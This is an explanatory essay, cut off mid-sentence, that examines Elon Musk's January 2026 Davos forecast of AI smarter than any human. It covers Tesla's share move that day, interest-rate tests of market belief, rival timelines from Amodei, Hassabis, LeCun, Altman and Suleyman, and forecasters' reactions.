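The launch was very small. Molla cited an estimate that two or three of Tesla's roughly 50 robotaxis in the area were running without a monitor. Electrek's *Tesla starts Robotaxi rides without safety monitor in Austin* described a smaller service, usually with fewer than ten cars on the road at once. Tesla had reported nine crashes there in six months.

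Evidence from just three cars that Tesla's self-driving software works could raise the share price by a few percent, because much of what investors pay for Tesla depends on what that software may one day earn. The investment bank Morgan Stanley had written the day before that removing the safety drivers was a "precursor" to letting customers' own cars drive unsupervised. It expected 1,000 Tesla robotaxis by the end of 2026 and perhaps 5 million by 2040. Tasha Keeney of the fund manager ARK thought robotaxi platforms could together be worth more than 30 trillion dollars by 2030. But Morgan Stanley's target price for the shares was 425 dollars, below even Wednesday's close. The launch was also not a great surprise, since Musk had said in December that Tesla was testing cars with nobody inside, and in principle a share price reacts only to news that investors did not expect.

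The launch was also more limited than the post suggested. Joe Tegtmeyer, who films Tesla's Texas sites with a drone, posted a video the same day that showed two robotaxis, each with a black Tesla close behind. Electrek concluded that Tesla had moved its safety monitors into the trailing cars, so "no safety monitor in the car" was literally true but misleading. McDee (2026), in *Tesla stock jumps on "Driverless" claims, but video reveals a different story*, added that a taxi that needs a second car and a paid driver costs more than an ordinary taxi. Shaikh was more cautious, writing that the purpose of the trailing cars was unclear and that Tesla had not replied to questions. That caution was justified, because a video taken from outside doesn't show what the people in the second car could do. The video did not immediately undo the rise in Tesla's shares, which gained a little more in after-hours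 trading.

FXOpen instead attributed the rise to Musk's statement at Davos that Tesla would sell Optimus robots to the public by the end of 2027. The broker put the expected price at 20,000 to 30,000 dollars and recalled Musk's view that Optimus could make up 80 percent of Tesla's value. FXOpen's own observation about the opening price counts against this explanation, at least for the first part of the gain. The date was also not clearly good news. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recalled in *Elon Musk predicts ‘agonizingly slow’ Cybercab and Optimus rollout*, for Fortune, that Musk had earlier hoped for high-volume production of Optimus in 2026, and two days before the talk he had warned of a slow start.

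*Why Tesla (TSLA) Stock Is Up Today* (Omotosho, 2026), published by the stock-research site StockStory at 2:25 p.m., attributed the rise to relief over tariffs. President Trump had threatened European countries with tariffs for opposing his wish to acquire Greenland, and share prices had fallen sharply. He then announced the framework of a deal and called the tariffs off. This fits the early rise better than the other explanations, since investors knew about it before the market opened. But they also knew on Wednesday, when Tesla gained about 3 percent, so at least some of the relief was already in the price. Omotosho reported that the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, rose 1.2 percent, while WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday, 1/22/2026* (2026) gives 0.5 percent at the close. The higher figure may have been Wednesday's.

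None of these reports mentioned Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human. The closest thing to it was a line in the robotaxi post inviting engineers to join Tesla and solve "real-world AI", which Musk thought "likely to lead to AGI". He gave no date, and the line reads as a recruiting pitch.

Investors had good reasons to ignore the forecast. They had heard a firmer version two weeks earlier on the *Moonshots* podcast. It was also about AI in general, and Musk's chatbot company was xAI, not Tesla. If investors had taken the forecast as news that superhuman AI was imminent, they would have had at least as much reason to buy shares in Alphabet or AI chipmakers. But the Nasdaq composite, which includes many technology companies, rose only 0.9 percent.

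### What a single day's gain can show

Economists have a standard method for separating a company's own news from the market's, called an event study. It needs two quantities. Beta is the number of percent by which a share tends to move when the whole market moves 1 percent. The abnormal return is what remains of a share's gain after subtracting the part that the market would predict:

abnormal return = actual return − beta × market return

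The S&P 500 rose 37.73 points, or 0.55 percent, to 6,913.35 that Thursday. Estimates of Tesla's beta vary with the period and the index, but 2 is a reasonable assumption. On that assumption, the market's rise accounts for 2 × 0.55 = 1.1 percentage points of Tesla's 4.15 percent gain, leaving about 3 points unexplained.

The result does not depend much on the assumed beta. A beta of 1 leaves 3.6 points of the gain unexplained by the market, and a beta of 3 leaves 2.5. Beta would have to be above 7 for the market to explain the whole gain. The tariff explanation therefore probably accounts for about a quarter of the rise, unless tariffs on Europe mattered to Tesla far more than general market moves usually do. Omotosho's figure of 1.2 percent for the market would have made it appear to account for 2.4 points.

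Whether the other 3 points need explaining depends on how much Tesla's shares usually move in a day. Omotosho counted 37 moves of more than 5 percent over the previous year, or about 14.7 percent of the year's roughly 252 trading days. If daily returns followed a normal distribution centred on zero, 14.7 percent of them would lie more than 1.45 standard deviations from zero. Five percent would then equal 1.45 standard deviations, so one standard deviation would be about 3.4 percent.

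An abnormal return of 3 points is less than one standard deviation. On these assumptions, Tesla's shares would have an abnormal return at least that large, up or down, on more than a third of trading days. Researchers usually look for about two standard deviations before they call a return unusual, which for Tesla would have meant a gain nearly 7 points above the return predicted from the market.

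This estimate probably makes the day look more ordinary than it was. Share returns have more quiet days and more extreme ones than a bell curve predicts, so a standard deviation calculated from the extremes is too large for a typical day. The 3.4 percent also includes swings of the whole market, which the abnormal return leaves out. Tesla's shares had also been calmer lately. Asianet Newsable called Thursday their best session in two months, whereas a standard deviation of 3.4 percent implies a gain that large about every nine trading days. If the normal swing that winter was nearer 2 percent, 3 points would be one and a half standard deviations, noticeable but short of the usual threshold.

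The size of Tesla's gain does not show its cause, because at least three pieces of news could have moved the shares that day. Subtracting the market's rise removes only the effects Tesla shared with other companies. Minute-by-minute prices would help, since a jump within seconds of Musk's post, with no change during his talk, would be strong evidence that the robotaxi news raised the price. The published reports give only scattered prices. These suggest that the robotaxi news lifted the shares in the afternoon, and that the morning's rise came from tariff relief or chance.

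Tesla's shares had lost the gain by early March, when they closed near 406 dollars, about 10 percent below their close on the day of the talk and 6 percent below the close before it. Tesla had announced its fourth-quarter 2025 results on 28 January, with revenue down 3 percent from a year earlier but slightly above expectations. *Tesla reveals $2 billion investment in Elon Musk’s xAI* (Mathews, 2026), published in Fortune, reported that the shares rose about 1.8 percent in after-hours trading that day. Tesla also ended production of two car models to make room for building Optimus, and put 2 billion dollars into xAI, which gave its shareholders a direct stake in Musk's AI company. Since six weeks of other news came between the talk and the March close, the fall, like the rise, is weak evidence of how investors received the Davos forecast.

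### What a market that believed the forecast would look like

Tesla's share price would be a poor test of belief in the forecast even on a day without other news. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) gives several reasons why share prices are hard to interpret this way. The company that builds the decisive AI may not be publicly traded. Neither xAI nor OpenAI was in January 2026. A government might seize the profits, and all shares would be worth nothing if the AI killed everyone. Fast growth also raises interest rates, which makes future profits worth less today, so share prices could fall even on news of a coming boom.

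They proposed watching long-term real interest rates instead, meaning interest rates minus expected inflation. Their argument concerns transformative AI, which they define as AI that either makes the world economy grow by more than 30 percent a year or causes human extinction.

If people expect the boom, they expect to be far richer in ten years, so an extra dollar is worth more to them now than it will be then. They save less and try to borrow more, which lets lenders charge higher interest. If people expect extinction, they also save less, because they don't expect to live to use their savings, and interest rates rise in that case too. Since either expectation would raise rates, a high rate could not show which one investors held.

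A textbook formula known as the Ramsey rule gives the size of the effect:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience (including the chance that they die before spending the money), g is the growth of consumption, and σ is their willingness to shift spending from one year to another. With ρ at 1 percent and σ at 1, growth of 1 percent gives a real interest rate of 2 percent, which is close to the rate in rich countries. Growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent. The usual estimates of σ run from 0.2, which would put that rate at 151 percent, to 2, which would put it at 16 percent, so the exact figure means little. Every rate in that range is far above what US government bonds have paid.

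The effect would appear even if investors weren't certain. If they saw a 10 percent chance that one of the two outcomes would arrive well before a ten-year bond pays out, the bond should cost about 10 percent less, because in those cases its owner would be either very rich or dead and the payment would be worth almost nothing to them. Spread over ten years, that discount adds roughly one percentage point to the bond's yield, the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price.

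A one-day jump in yields of that size would have been a bigger story than Greenland, and WTOP's summary of the markets on 22 January, which covers shares, gold and the dollar, doesn't mention one. A smaller move would be hard to interpret because the tariff news also affected bonds. The forecast contained no new evidence about AI, and an investor who already agreed with Musk had no reason to trade on hearing him again. The level of interest rates is therefore a better test than their change on the day. Basil Halperin, one of the three economists, discussed why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not yet showing up in interest rates in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded on 31 March 2026.

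The same economists had given two possible explanations for low rates in an earlier post, *AGI and the EMH* (the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors can know). Either transformative AI is a long way off and the market is right, or the market is badly underestimating how soon it will come. Musk could accept that rates are low and choose the second explanation.

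Musk could also reply that he had forecast AI smarter than any human, not growth of 30 percent a year. Even with such AI, the need for factories, power stations and permits might still slow growth. But that reply would fit less well with the rest of his talk, in which he told Fink that people were headed for a future of "amazing abundance".

### Does the interest-rate test work?

The evidence for the link between growth and interest rates is fairly good, though most of it comes from ordinary times. Chow and colleagues measured real rates directly from inflation-linked bonds and compared them with surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries. When forecasters raised their expectation of long-run growth by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. The relationship explained at most a tenth of the variation in rates. The evidence for the extinction half of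 the argument is only indirect. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. In the United States, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

Bond investors' reactions to actual AI news suggest the opposite. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US government bond yields around 30 major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. This is also an event study, but unrelated news tends to average out over 30 events, which it cannot do over a single Thursday in January. Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. An earlier version, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), found a similar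 fall using only the releases from 2023 and 2024.

In the longer study, the two economists sorted the releases by whether forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their date for general AI earlier or later around each release. Yields fell mostly around the releases where forecasters moved the date earlier, though yields should have risen then if short timelines raise interest rates.

In a simple economic model, this result implies that the average release led investors either to expect consumption to grow about 0.05 percentage points a year more slowly, or to lower their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or an end to scarcity, by about 0.1 percentage points. Perhaps each new AI model reassured people that AI would be a normal technology, but it is strange that this would happen mainly when the models were better than forecasters had expected.

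Other economists have tried to explain how faster AI progress could lower interest rates. In a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University, AI that can automate most human labour raises growth from 2 to 11 percent a year while the safe interest rate falls to near zero, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Andrews and Farboodi describe the mechanism as a shift of wealth to people who own risky assets such as shares. The households whose saving sets the price of safe bonds expect to consume less, so they want more safe savings, which pushes yields down. Other proposals are that the gains go to rich people who save most of their income, or that AI makes government bonds safer by improving the government's finances.

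If Maresca is right, low interest rates don't show that investors reject short timelines. In his model, the economy grows at 11 percent. That is well below the 30 percent in the original argument but still extraordinary, and bond yields would not show that investors expected it.

Chow and colleagues had listed conditions under which their argument fails for the boom, though not for extinction. If AI keeps inventing things worth buying, an extra dollar may stay valuable however rich people become. It may also stay valuable if people care only about how they compare with their neighbours, since a boom that lifts everyone equally leaves them no more satisfied. Great uncertainty also lowers rates, because people save in case things go badly. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected more generally that economic growth "is not really one thing".

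By the middle of 2026 professional investors also disagreed about whether AI would raise or lower interest rates. PIMCO, one of the world's largest bond managers, found no consistent evidence in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* that AI news had raised rates, and expected AI to lower them in the medium term. The paper cited Andrews and Farboodi, so its evidence is not entirely independent of theirs. A Reuters columnist thought AI might at last be raising long-term yields, and quoted a Barclays study that predicted higher productivity and heavy investment would push up real rates. Some of the rise in yields came from expensive oil, which had increased inflation, and the part due to AI reflected higher spending plans. Companies have to borrow for data centres whether or not the AI inside them turns out smarter than any human, so yields could rise even if few bond investors believed Musk's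 dates.

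## What other AI leaders were forecasting at the time

Some of the people building advanced AI had timelines similar to Musk's. Two days before he spoke, the heads of two competitors of Musk's company, xAI, compared their forecasts on a Davos stage. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thought AI might be better than humans at everything in one to two years. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, saw an even chance of artificial general intelligence by the end of the decade.

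### Amodei's dates

Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) lists the session as half an hour long, on 20 January. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, reminded Amodei that he had predicted a year earlier that a model would be able to do everything a human could, at the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields, by 2026 or 2027. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he replied that he didn't think this would "turn out to be that far off". He later estimated that AI would be better than humans at everything in "maybe one to two years, maybe a little longer than that".

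He gave a shorter timeline for programming, saying AI "might be six to 12 months away" from doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do from start to finish.

Press coverage that week dropped a "might" from Amodei's forecasts as well as Musk's. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune's *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* that Amodei said AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year and that half of white-collar jobs would disappear within five years. In the transcript, the white-collar forecast covers only entry-level jobs, over one to five years.

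Amodei hedged again in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay he published within a week of the session. He wrote that powerful AI could be "as little as 1–2 years away" but also "considerably further out". He asked readers to imagine a "country of geniuses" appearing in about 2027, with 50 million inhabitants, each far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted a firmer sentence from the essay, which said AI would be better than people at nearly everything within a few years if exponential progress continued. Amodei wrote that this progress was not certain to continue.

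Dario Amodei gave probabilities in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on 13 February. According to Patel's transcript, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he was 90 percent sure of getting the country of geniuses within ten years, and later said 95 or 99 percent. He called it "more like a 50/50 thing" that it would take one to two years, or maybe one to three. His remaining doubt was about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery or writing a novel. For programming from start to finish, he now said one or two years, later than the six to 12 months he had given at Davos three weeks before.

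### Hassabis's definition and dates

Hassabis told Minton Beddoes that he was "still on the same kind of timeline" as a year earlier, when he had put the chance of AGI by the end of the decade at 50 percent. Later in the session he gave a range of "five to 10 years". He repeated that range on Kantrowitz's podcast, recorded at Davos (*Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy*).

Hassabis's two forecasts don't quite match. Five to ten years from January 2026 is 2031 to 2036, so that range begins at about the time by which he gives AGI a 50 percent chance. His definition may explain part of the difference. He gave the 50 percent chance for a system with all human cognitive abilities, while on the podcast he gave five to ten years for a system that also had physical intelligence, like that of athletes. But he also counted robotics as part of AGI in the session with Amodei, so he may have been speaking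 loosely.

Hassabis says AGI must have all human cognitive abilities, including those of the greatest scientists and artists. It must be able to come up with an important conjecture rather than just prove someone else's, or develop a theory like Einstein's general relativity, or create a new genre of art as Picasso and Mozart did. He told Kantrowitz that today's systems were "nowhere near that". He reserves the word superintelligence for abilities that no human brain could have, such as thinking in 14 dimensions. An AI smarter than any human, on the strict reading of Musk's phrase, might therefore only just count as AGI to Hassabis.

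Hassabis also called Musk's claim that the singularity had begun "very premature" in an interview with Bloomberg, according to a summary, Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026). The singularity is the point at which AI improves itself faster than people can understand or control. Four months later, Hassabis said that humanity was standing in the "foothills of the singularity" and that AGI could arrive in four years or sooner (Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026)). His tone had changed more than his date, since four years from May 2026 is still 2030.

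### LeCun, Altman and Suleyman

Yann LeCun won the Turing Award, computer science's most prestigious prize, for his work on neural networks. He left Meta in November 2025 to found a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. At Davos he objected to nearly every large AI company's reliance on large language models (LLMs). These models underlie chatbots and learn mainly by predicting the next piece of a text. In a talk that Kahn reported, LeCun said that AI would never reach human level "by training LLMs or by training on text only".

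The word "never" in that sentence applies to the method. Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026) summarizes another Davos interview, in which LeCun put human-level AI within about ten years and rejected forecasts of "next year". Ten years overlaps with Hassabis's range. LeCun gave no probability, and he dislikes the term AGI because he thinks human intelligence is not general. In April he was still telling an audience that language models were not the future of AI (Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026)).

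Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, did not go to Davos. His most recent statement on the subject came from an interview about five weeks earlier. He proposed agreeing that AGI "kinda went whooshing by", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*. He described a "fuzzy period" in which some people think companies have already built AGI and others don't. This is a proposal about how to use the term more than a forecast, since Altman admitted that the industry had never defined it.

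He defined superintelligence but gave no date for it. Such a system could do a better job than any person, even one with AI to help, as president of the United States, head of a major company or scientist in charge of a very large laboratory. Kahn described the superintelligence Altman had in mind as AI smarter than all humans combined, which is a much higher standard.

In October 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an AI that could work as a research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He called these internal goals and said OpenAI might fail to meet them.

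In February, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told the *Financial Times* that he expected "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks". He said "most of those tasks will be fully automated" within 12 to 18 months, referring to the work of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff. The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* quoted him in full and kept "most" in its headline. Fortune's *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months* (Angelo, 2026) used "all white-collar work" in its headline and reported that Suleyman's reason was the exponential growth in computing power.

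Suleyman's forecast is less ambitious than Musk's about AI's abilities, since AI would have to match ordinary professionals, not surpass the best ones. But it is more ambitious about adoption. To automate most of their tasks by August 2027, offices must also buy the AI, trust it and reorganise around it, none of which Musk's forecast requires. Angelo pointed out that lawyers and accountants had so far used AI mostly for jobs such as document review, with marginal gains in productivity.

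### Can language models reach human level?

A technical dispute about what language models can learn underlies these dates. Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) over trillions of tokens of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as solving mathematics problems and writing programs, and the training process rewards successful attempts. The model's internal settings stay the same after the company releases it. Whatever a user tells it goes into the context window, the text the model can take into account at one time.

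Hassabis thought AGI probably needed one or two more big breakthroughs, and the gaps he named at Davos follow from this design:

- **Learning from few examples.** A person can pick up a new idea from a handful of cases, while a model in training needs far more.
- **Continual learning.** A released model can look things up, but using it does not change it. Hassabis said that Google DeepMind had built systems that kept learning in games such as Go, and that nobody had yet managed this for the messier real world.
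- **Long-term memory.** He wanted a system that stores what is important and discards the rest, as the brain does, instead of holding everything in an ever longer context window.
- **Planning.** People spend four years on a degree to get a better job in ten years' time. AI could plan only over short periods.

Amodei conceded to Patel that the first gap is a real puzzle, because people don't need trillions of words to learn a language. But he doubted it mattered. Evolution gives the human brain its starting structure, while a model starts from random numbers, so he placed pre-training somewhere between evolution and a person's own learning. Once trained, a model learns quickly from whatever is in its context window, and a million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read. Amodei thought this kind of learning and the model's very broad knowledge "may just be enough" for the country of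 geniuses without continual learning, though he also saw a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two.

Patel answered with the example of his video editors, who become valuable over about six months as they learn his taste and what his audience likes. He said language models did perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job of picking clips from a transcript, and he could not coach them to do better. He suspected that programming was a special case, because the existing code records most of what a new programmer has to learn, and few other jobs have such a record. Amodei replied that an AI with full use of a computer could read the old interviews, the audience's comments and the history of past edits. When Patel said that models get worse as the context window gets very long, Amodei called this an engineering problem.

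Patel's example weakens the strict reading of Musk's forecast more than the broad one. Experts in many fields rely on knowledge that nobody has written down, and an AI that can't learn it on the job will not match the best of them. That AI could still be better overall than any one person.

LeCun's objection is more fundamental. He argues that an intelligent system needs a world model, an internal model of how things behave that lets it predict the results of its actions, because it can't plan without one. His evidence is that AI can pass the bar exam and write code, yet no robots do housework and no cars can drive themselves everywhere. A 17-year-old learns to drive in about ten hours, while self-driving systems have had millions of hours of training data.

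According to IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, he also says that the text that trains a large language model would take a person half a million years to read, but a four-year-old has taken in a comparable amount of data through the eyes in about 16,000 waking hours. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because it counts raw data, and much of what a child sees barely changes from one second to the next, whereas people write text to convey something. It does show that text is not the only large source of data, and that children learn about the physical world without reading.

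LeCun's alternative learns mostly from video. A program that tries to predict every detail of the next frame will fail, because nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move. His joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) converts the video into a more abstract description and makes its predictions at that level, "ignoring the details you can’t predict", as he told MIT Technology Review in an interview quoted in *Yann LeCun's new venture is a contrarian bet against large language models* (rbanffy, 2026). According to Stellar Moments, early versions could detect physically impossible events, such as a ball stopping in mid-air.

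Hassabis rejected LeCun's view that language models are a dead end. He was sure that current large models would be a key component of AGI, but unsure whether they would be enough on their own. He also wanted world models, but he thought Google's video generator already had some intuitive grasp of how liquids and objects behave. Google trains its Gemini models on images and video as well as text, so "training on text only" does not describe them. Hassabis and LeCun therefore disagree mainly about whether to add what is missing to existing models or start again.

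Musk could be right about his date even if LeCun is right about robots. On the *Moonshots* podcast, Musk did not seem to count manual skill as part of AGI, and AI might outdo everyone at mathematics or law without being able to load a dishwasher. LeCun's argument counts against the forecast only if long projects in an office or a laboratory also require the ability to predict consequences. LeCun thinks they do, and says he can't imagine reliable AI agents without it.

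### The case for scaling and AI-written code

Amodei has held since 2017 that clever new methods matter little. Under his "big blob of compute" hypothesis, progress depends mainly on the amount of computing, the amount and variety of data, the length of training, and a goal that the model can keep getting better at. He told Patel that reinforcement learning was now showing the same pattern as pre-training. On mathematics contests, for example, scores rise with the logarithm of training time, so each tenfold increase adds about the same number of points.

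That pattern is encouraging as long as companies can keep multiplying the computing power they use. In *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, Albergotti (2026) reported Hassabis as saying that shortages of computer parts such as high-bandwidth memory and a retreat from open research were holding AI back. Musk had named electricity as the bottleneck.

The second part of Amodei's case is a feedback loop in which AI that is good at programming and research helps build the next AI, which is better at both. In February he estimated that coding models were speeding up Anthropic's work by 15 to 20 percent overall, compared with perhaps 5 percent six months earlier. At 20 percent, a year's work takes ten months. The speedup would have to be much larger to shorten Hassabis's timeline to Amodei's.

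Amodei himself mentioned what limits this growth, a rule from computer science called Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose AI does 80 percent of the work of AI research ten times faster. The research as a whole then goes 1 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6, times faster. Even if that 80 percent took no time, the research could go at most five times faster, because the other 20 percent would take as long as before. At Davos, Amodei gave chip manufacturing and training time as examples of steps that AI can't easily shorten.

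Hassabis thought the loop could work in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. In the natural sciences, someone may have to make a chemical compound and test it, and he thought closing the loop there might require AGI first. Amodei said their difference over timelines "ultimately comes down to how fast you close the loop on coding".

Patel doubted that the speed-up was real. He cited a 2025 study by the nonprofit research group METR in which experienced programmers felt faster with AI but were about 20 percent slower. He also asked why the leading companies kept overtaking one another, rather than the one with the best coding model pulling steadily ahead. Amodei answered that the gains at Anthropic were unmistakable but had until recently been too small to affect the competition. His estimate of 5 percent is consistent with that answer, but he runs the company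 that sells the tool.

### Musk's dates beside the others

The table converts each forecast into calendar dates and sorts it by the reading of "smarter than any human" that it fits best. Any AI that meets the strict reading also meets the broad and narrow ones, so a date in the strict column implies that the other two would be met by then.

| Speaker | Strict reading: at least as good as the best human in every intellectual field | Broad reading: better overall than any one person | Narrow reading: better than every human in one demanding field |
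|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 22 January | The same dates as the broad reading, if he meant it strictly | Possibly by the end of 2026, at the latest by the end of 2027 | No separate date |
| Amodei, 20 January | January 2027 to January 2028, maybe a little later | No separate date | July 2026 to January 2027 for most or all software engineering, though this requires matching engineers, not beating them all |
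| Amodei, 13 February | No separate date | Even odds by early 2028 or early 2029; at least 90 percent by early 2036 | February 2027 to February 2028 for software engineering, on the same lower standard |
| Hassabis, January | 50 percent by the end of the decade; 2031 to 2036 with physical skills included | No separate date | No date, but he expects programming and mathematics first |
| LeCun, January | No date | Human-level AI within about ten years, but not from language models alone | No date |
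| Altman, October and December 2025 | No date | No date for superintelligence; AGI, undefined, has roughly arrived | Goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, with no requirement to beat the best human |
| Suleyman, February | No date | February to August 2027 for most professional tasks | No date |

Suleyman's forecast fits the broad reading even though he spoke only of human-level performance. An AI that was merely competent as a lawyer, accountant, project manager and marketer would be better across those four jobs than any one person, because nobody is competent at all of them.

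Musk's outer date, the end of 2027, was not unusual. It falls within Amodei's range of one to two years, and Amodei's phrase "better than humans at everything" is at least as demanding as "smarter than any human". *AI at Davos 2026*, a Euronews round-up of the week (Davies, 2026), gives Musk's date and Hassabis's five to ten years but no date from Amodei, which makes Musk look more isolated than he was.

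He was much more of an outlier in his confidence. Amodei's and Hassabis's probabilities can be converted into rough odds for Musk's deadline by assuming that the chance of success is the same in every year that the milestone has not yet arrived. If the total chance reaches 50 percent after *T* years, then

chance within t years = 1 − 2^(−t/T)

The end of 2027 was about 1.9 years away. Assuming a constant annual probability, Amodei's even odds at two or three years imply a 48 or 35 percent chance by then. Hassabis's 50 percent by the end of 2030 implies 24 percent, which is probably too high, because he thought breakthroughs were still missing and that would make the early years less likely than the later ones. The assumption suits Amodei better, since even odds at three years imply 90 percent at ten, the figure he gave. Musk's phrase "no later than" implies a probability well above 50 percent.

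Musk was also far more aggressive than the others in forecasting AI smarter than all of humanity collectively by 2030 or 2031. Hassabis saw a 50% chance of AI equalling the best individual humans at about that time. Amodei came closest to Musk with his forecast of AI equivalent to a country of 50 million geniuses in about 2027, but that is still less than AI smarter than all of humanity.

Altman's and Musk's forecasts differed less than they appear to. Altman seemed to be ahead of everyone because he placed AGI in the past, but his AGI was a vague and fairly low standard. Musk was still waiting for AI smarter than any human, which is closer to what Altman called superintelligence, and Altman gave no date for that.

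### What each speaker stood to gain

All of these forecasters had money or a company at stake, as Musk did with xAI. Altman gave his interview during a "Code Red" that OpenAI had declared after Google released a strong new model, Gemini 3. Kantrowitz (2025) reported in *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s Plan to Win, AI Personalization, Infrastructure Math* that OpenAI also had to find a way to pay for more than $1 trillion of infrastructure and that a public share offering was under discussion. A company in that position benefits if people believe it has already passed AGI.

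Hassabis said AGI should not become "a marketing term for commercial gain", and asked why companies that thought AGI was around the corner would bother with advertising. The question was fair, but Hassabis had a stake in it, since ChatGPT competes with Gemini and Google makes most of its money from advertising. He also told Kantrowitz his job was to make sure "we win either way", whether the AI boom was a bubble or not. A company with large existing businesses can accept a slower timeline than one that depends on investors.

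LeCun already thought language models would fall short before he started a company that needed investors to agree, so the company doesn't explain his opinion. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes him in May 2025, when he still worked for Meta, saying that scaling up language models would not lead to human-level AI. He told the Davos audience that this view had made him unpopular at Meta. In December 2025 he was in talks that would value the new company at about 3.5 billion dollars before it had launched, Smith (2025) reported in Fortune. In March 2026 it raised 1.03 billion dollars at that valuation (Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026)).

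Microsoft sells Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, and has invested billions in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Suleyman wanted the company to rely less on OpenAI and build leading models of its own. TechSpot reported that he told the *Financial Times* Microsoft hoped to win a large share of the business market with what he called "professional-grade AGI". Microsoft therefore planned to sell the kind of product that he forecast would soon do most office tasks.

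Anthropic was raising money too, and its revenue had grown about tenfold a year, to roughly 10 billion dollars in 2025. Amodei's short timeline also supported a policy he wanted, a ban on selling advanced chips to China, which he argued would give the United States time to slow down. Jordamøn (2026) noted in *The AI Debate at Davos* that this position put him at odds with the chipmaker Nvidia, which had invested billions in Anthropic. Nvidia later also invested in LeCun's company, so it had a stake in both sides of the argument over language models.

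Patel asked why Anthropic was not buying far more computing power if the country of geniuses was so near. Amodei said that if he committed to $1 trillion a year of computing for 2027 and revenue was only $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. He said he was fairly sure of the technology but not of how fast customers would pay for it. He was unwilling to risk the company on his dates, but Anthropic's caution doesn't show that he doubted them.

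## How researchers and forecasters judged the date

Few AI researchers responded specifically to the Davos forecast, but forecasters had published probabilities for similar milestones. Those that covered 2026 directly ranged from 3 to 12 percent. Unlike the executives at Davos, most of these researchers and forecasters had no AI company to finance.

### Who answered Musk

The most direct reply came from Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned for years about superhuman AI. The Star's *Elon Musk says ‘singularity’ is here* (2026), a reprinted Baltimore Sun story, opened with Musk's forecast and asked how close humanity was to being destroyed by its own creation. Bourgon wrote in an email that it was "difficult to know if we’ve reached that point yet". He seems to have meant the point at which AI surpasses people, because he then worried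 that it would be hard to tell when AI had crossed that boundary, which would leave little time for an international agreement. He neither endorsed Musk's date nor called it too early. In the same story, Nate Soares, who co-wrote a 2025 book on why superhuman AI would kill everyone, discussed the race to build it but not the date.

Before Musk spoke, Gary Marcus had written in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that "We won’t get to AGI in 2026 (or 7)" and had named Musk among those whose forecasts for 2025 had failed. He doubted that many people would still publicly disagree with him, but within weeks Musk and Amodei both did. Marcus counted sixteen of his seventeen "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. He expected to do less well in 2026 because researchers were trying more new approaches, which might lead to real progress.

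Support for Musk was also indirect. Yigit Ihlamur, an AI researcher and investor, said "Elon is right", but he was talking about the April 2024 forecast. In PYMNTS's *Elon Musk Predicts AI Will Surpass Human Intelligence by 2026, Sparking Debate*, he added that AI would become smarter than people in more areas, "but not all areas". He therefore accepted the narrow reading of "smarter than any human" but rejected the strict one.

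The researcher known as Davidad guessed at the end of 2025 that the "RSI loop on algorithms" would probably be closed by December 2026, according to the collection *2025 in AI predictions*. RSI is recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop in Amodei's argument. Closing that loop could lead to AI smarter than any human, but such AI might not exist until some time later.

*Nature* published a bolder claim on 2 February in the article *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*. A trader on the prediction site Manifold linked to it as an argument for "yes" in the comments on the question *Will we get AGI before 2027?* Even if the article is right, Musk could still be wrong, since human-level AI need not be smarter than every human.

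### Musk's record

Electrek (2026) objected to Musk's record. It wrote that he had been wrong about AI breakthroughs "every single time", and that after AGI failed to arrive in 2025 he had simply moved the date to 2026. "Every single time" goes too far, because the forecasts for 2029 that he made in 2022 and 2023 are still open. The objection is otherwise fair, but a poor record does not show that a particular date is wrong. It shows how little the forecast should change anyone's mind, which Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, makes exact:

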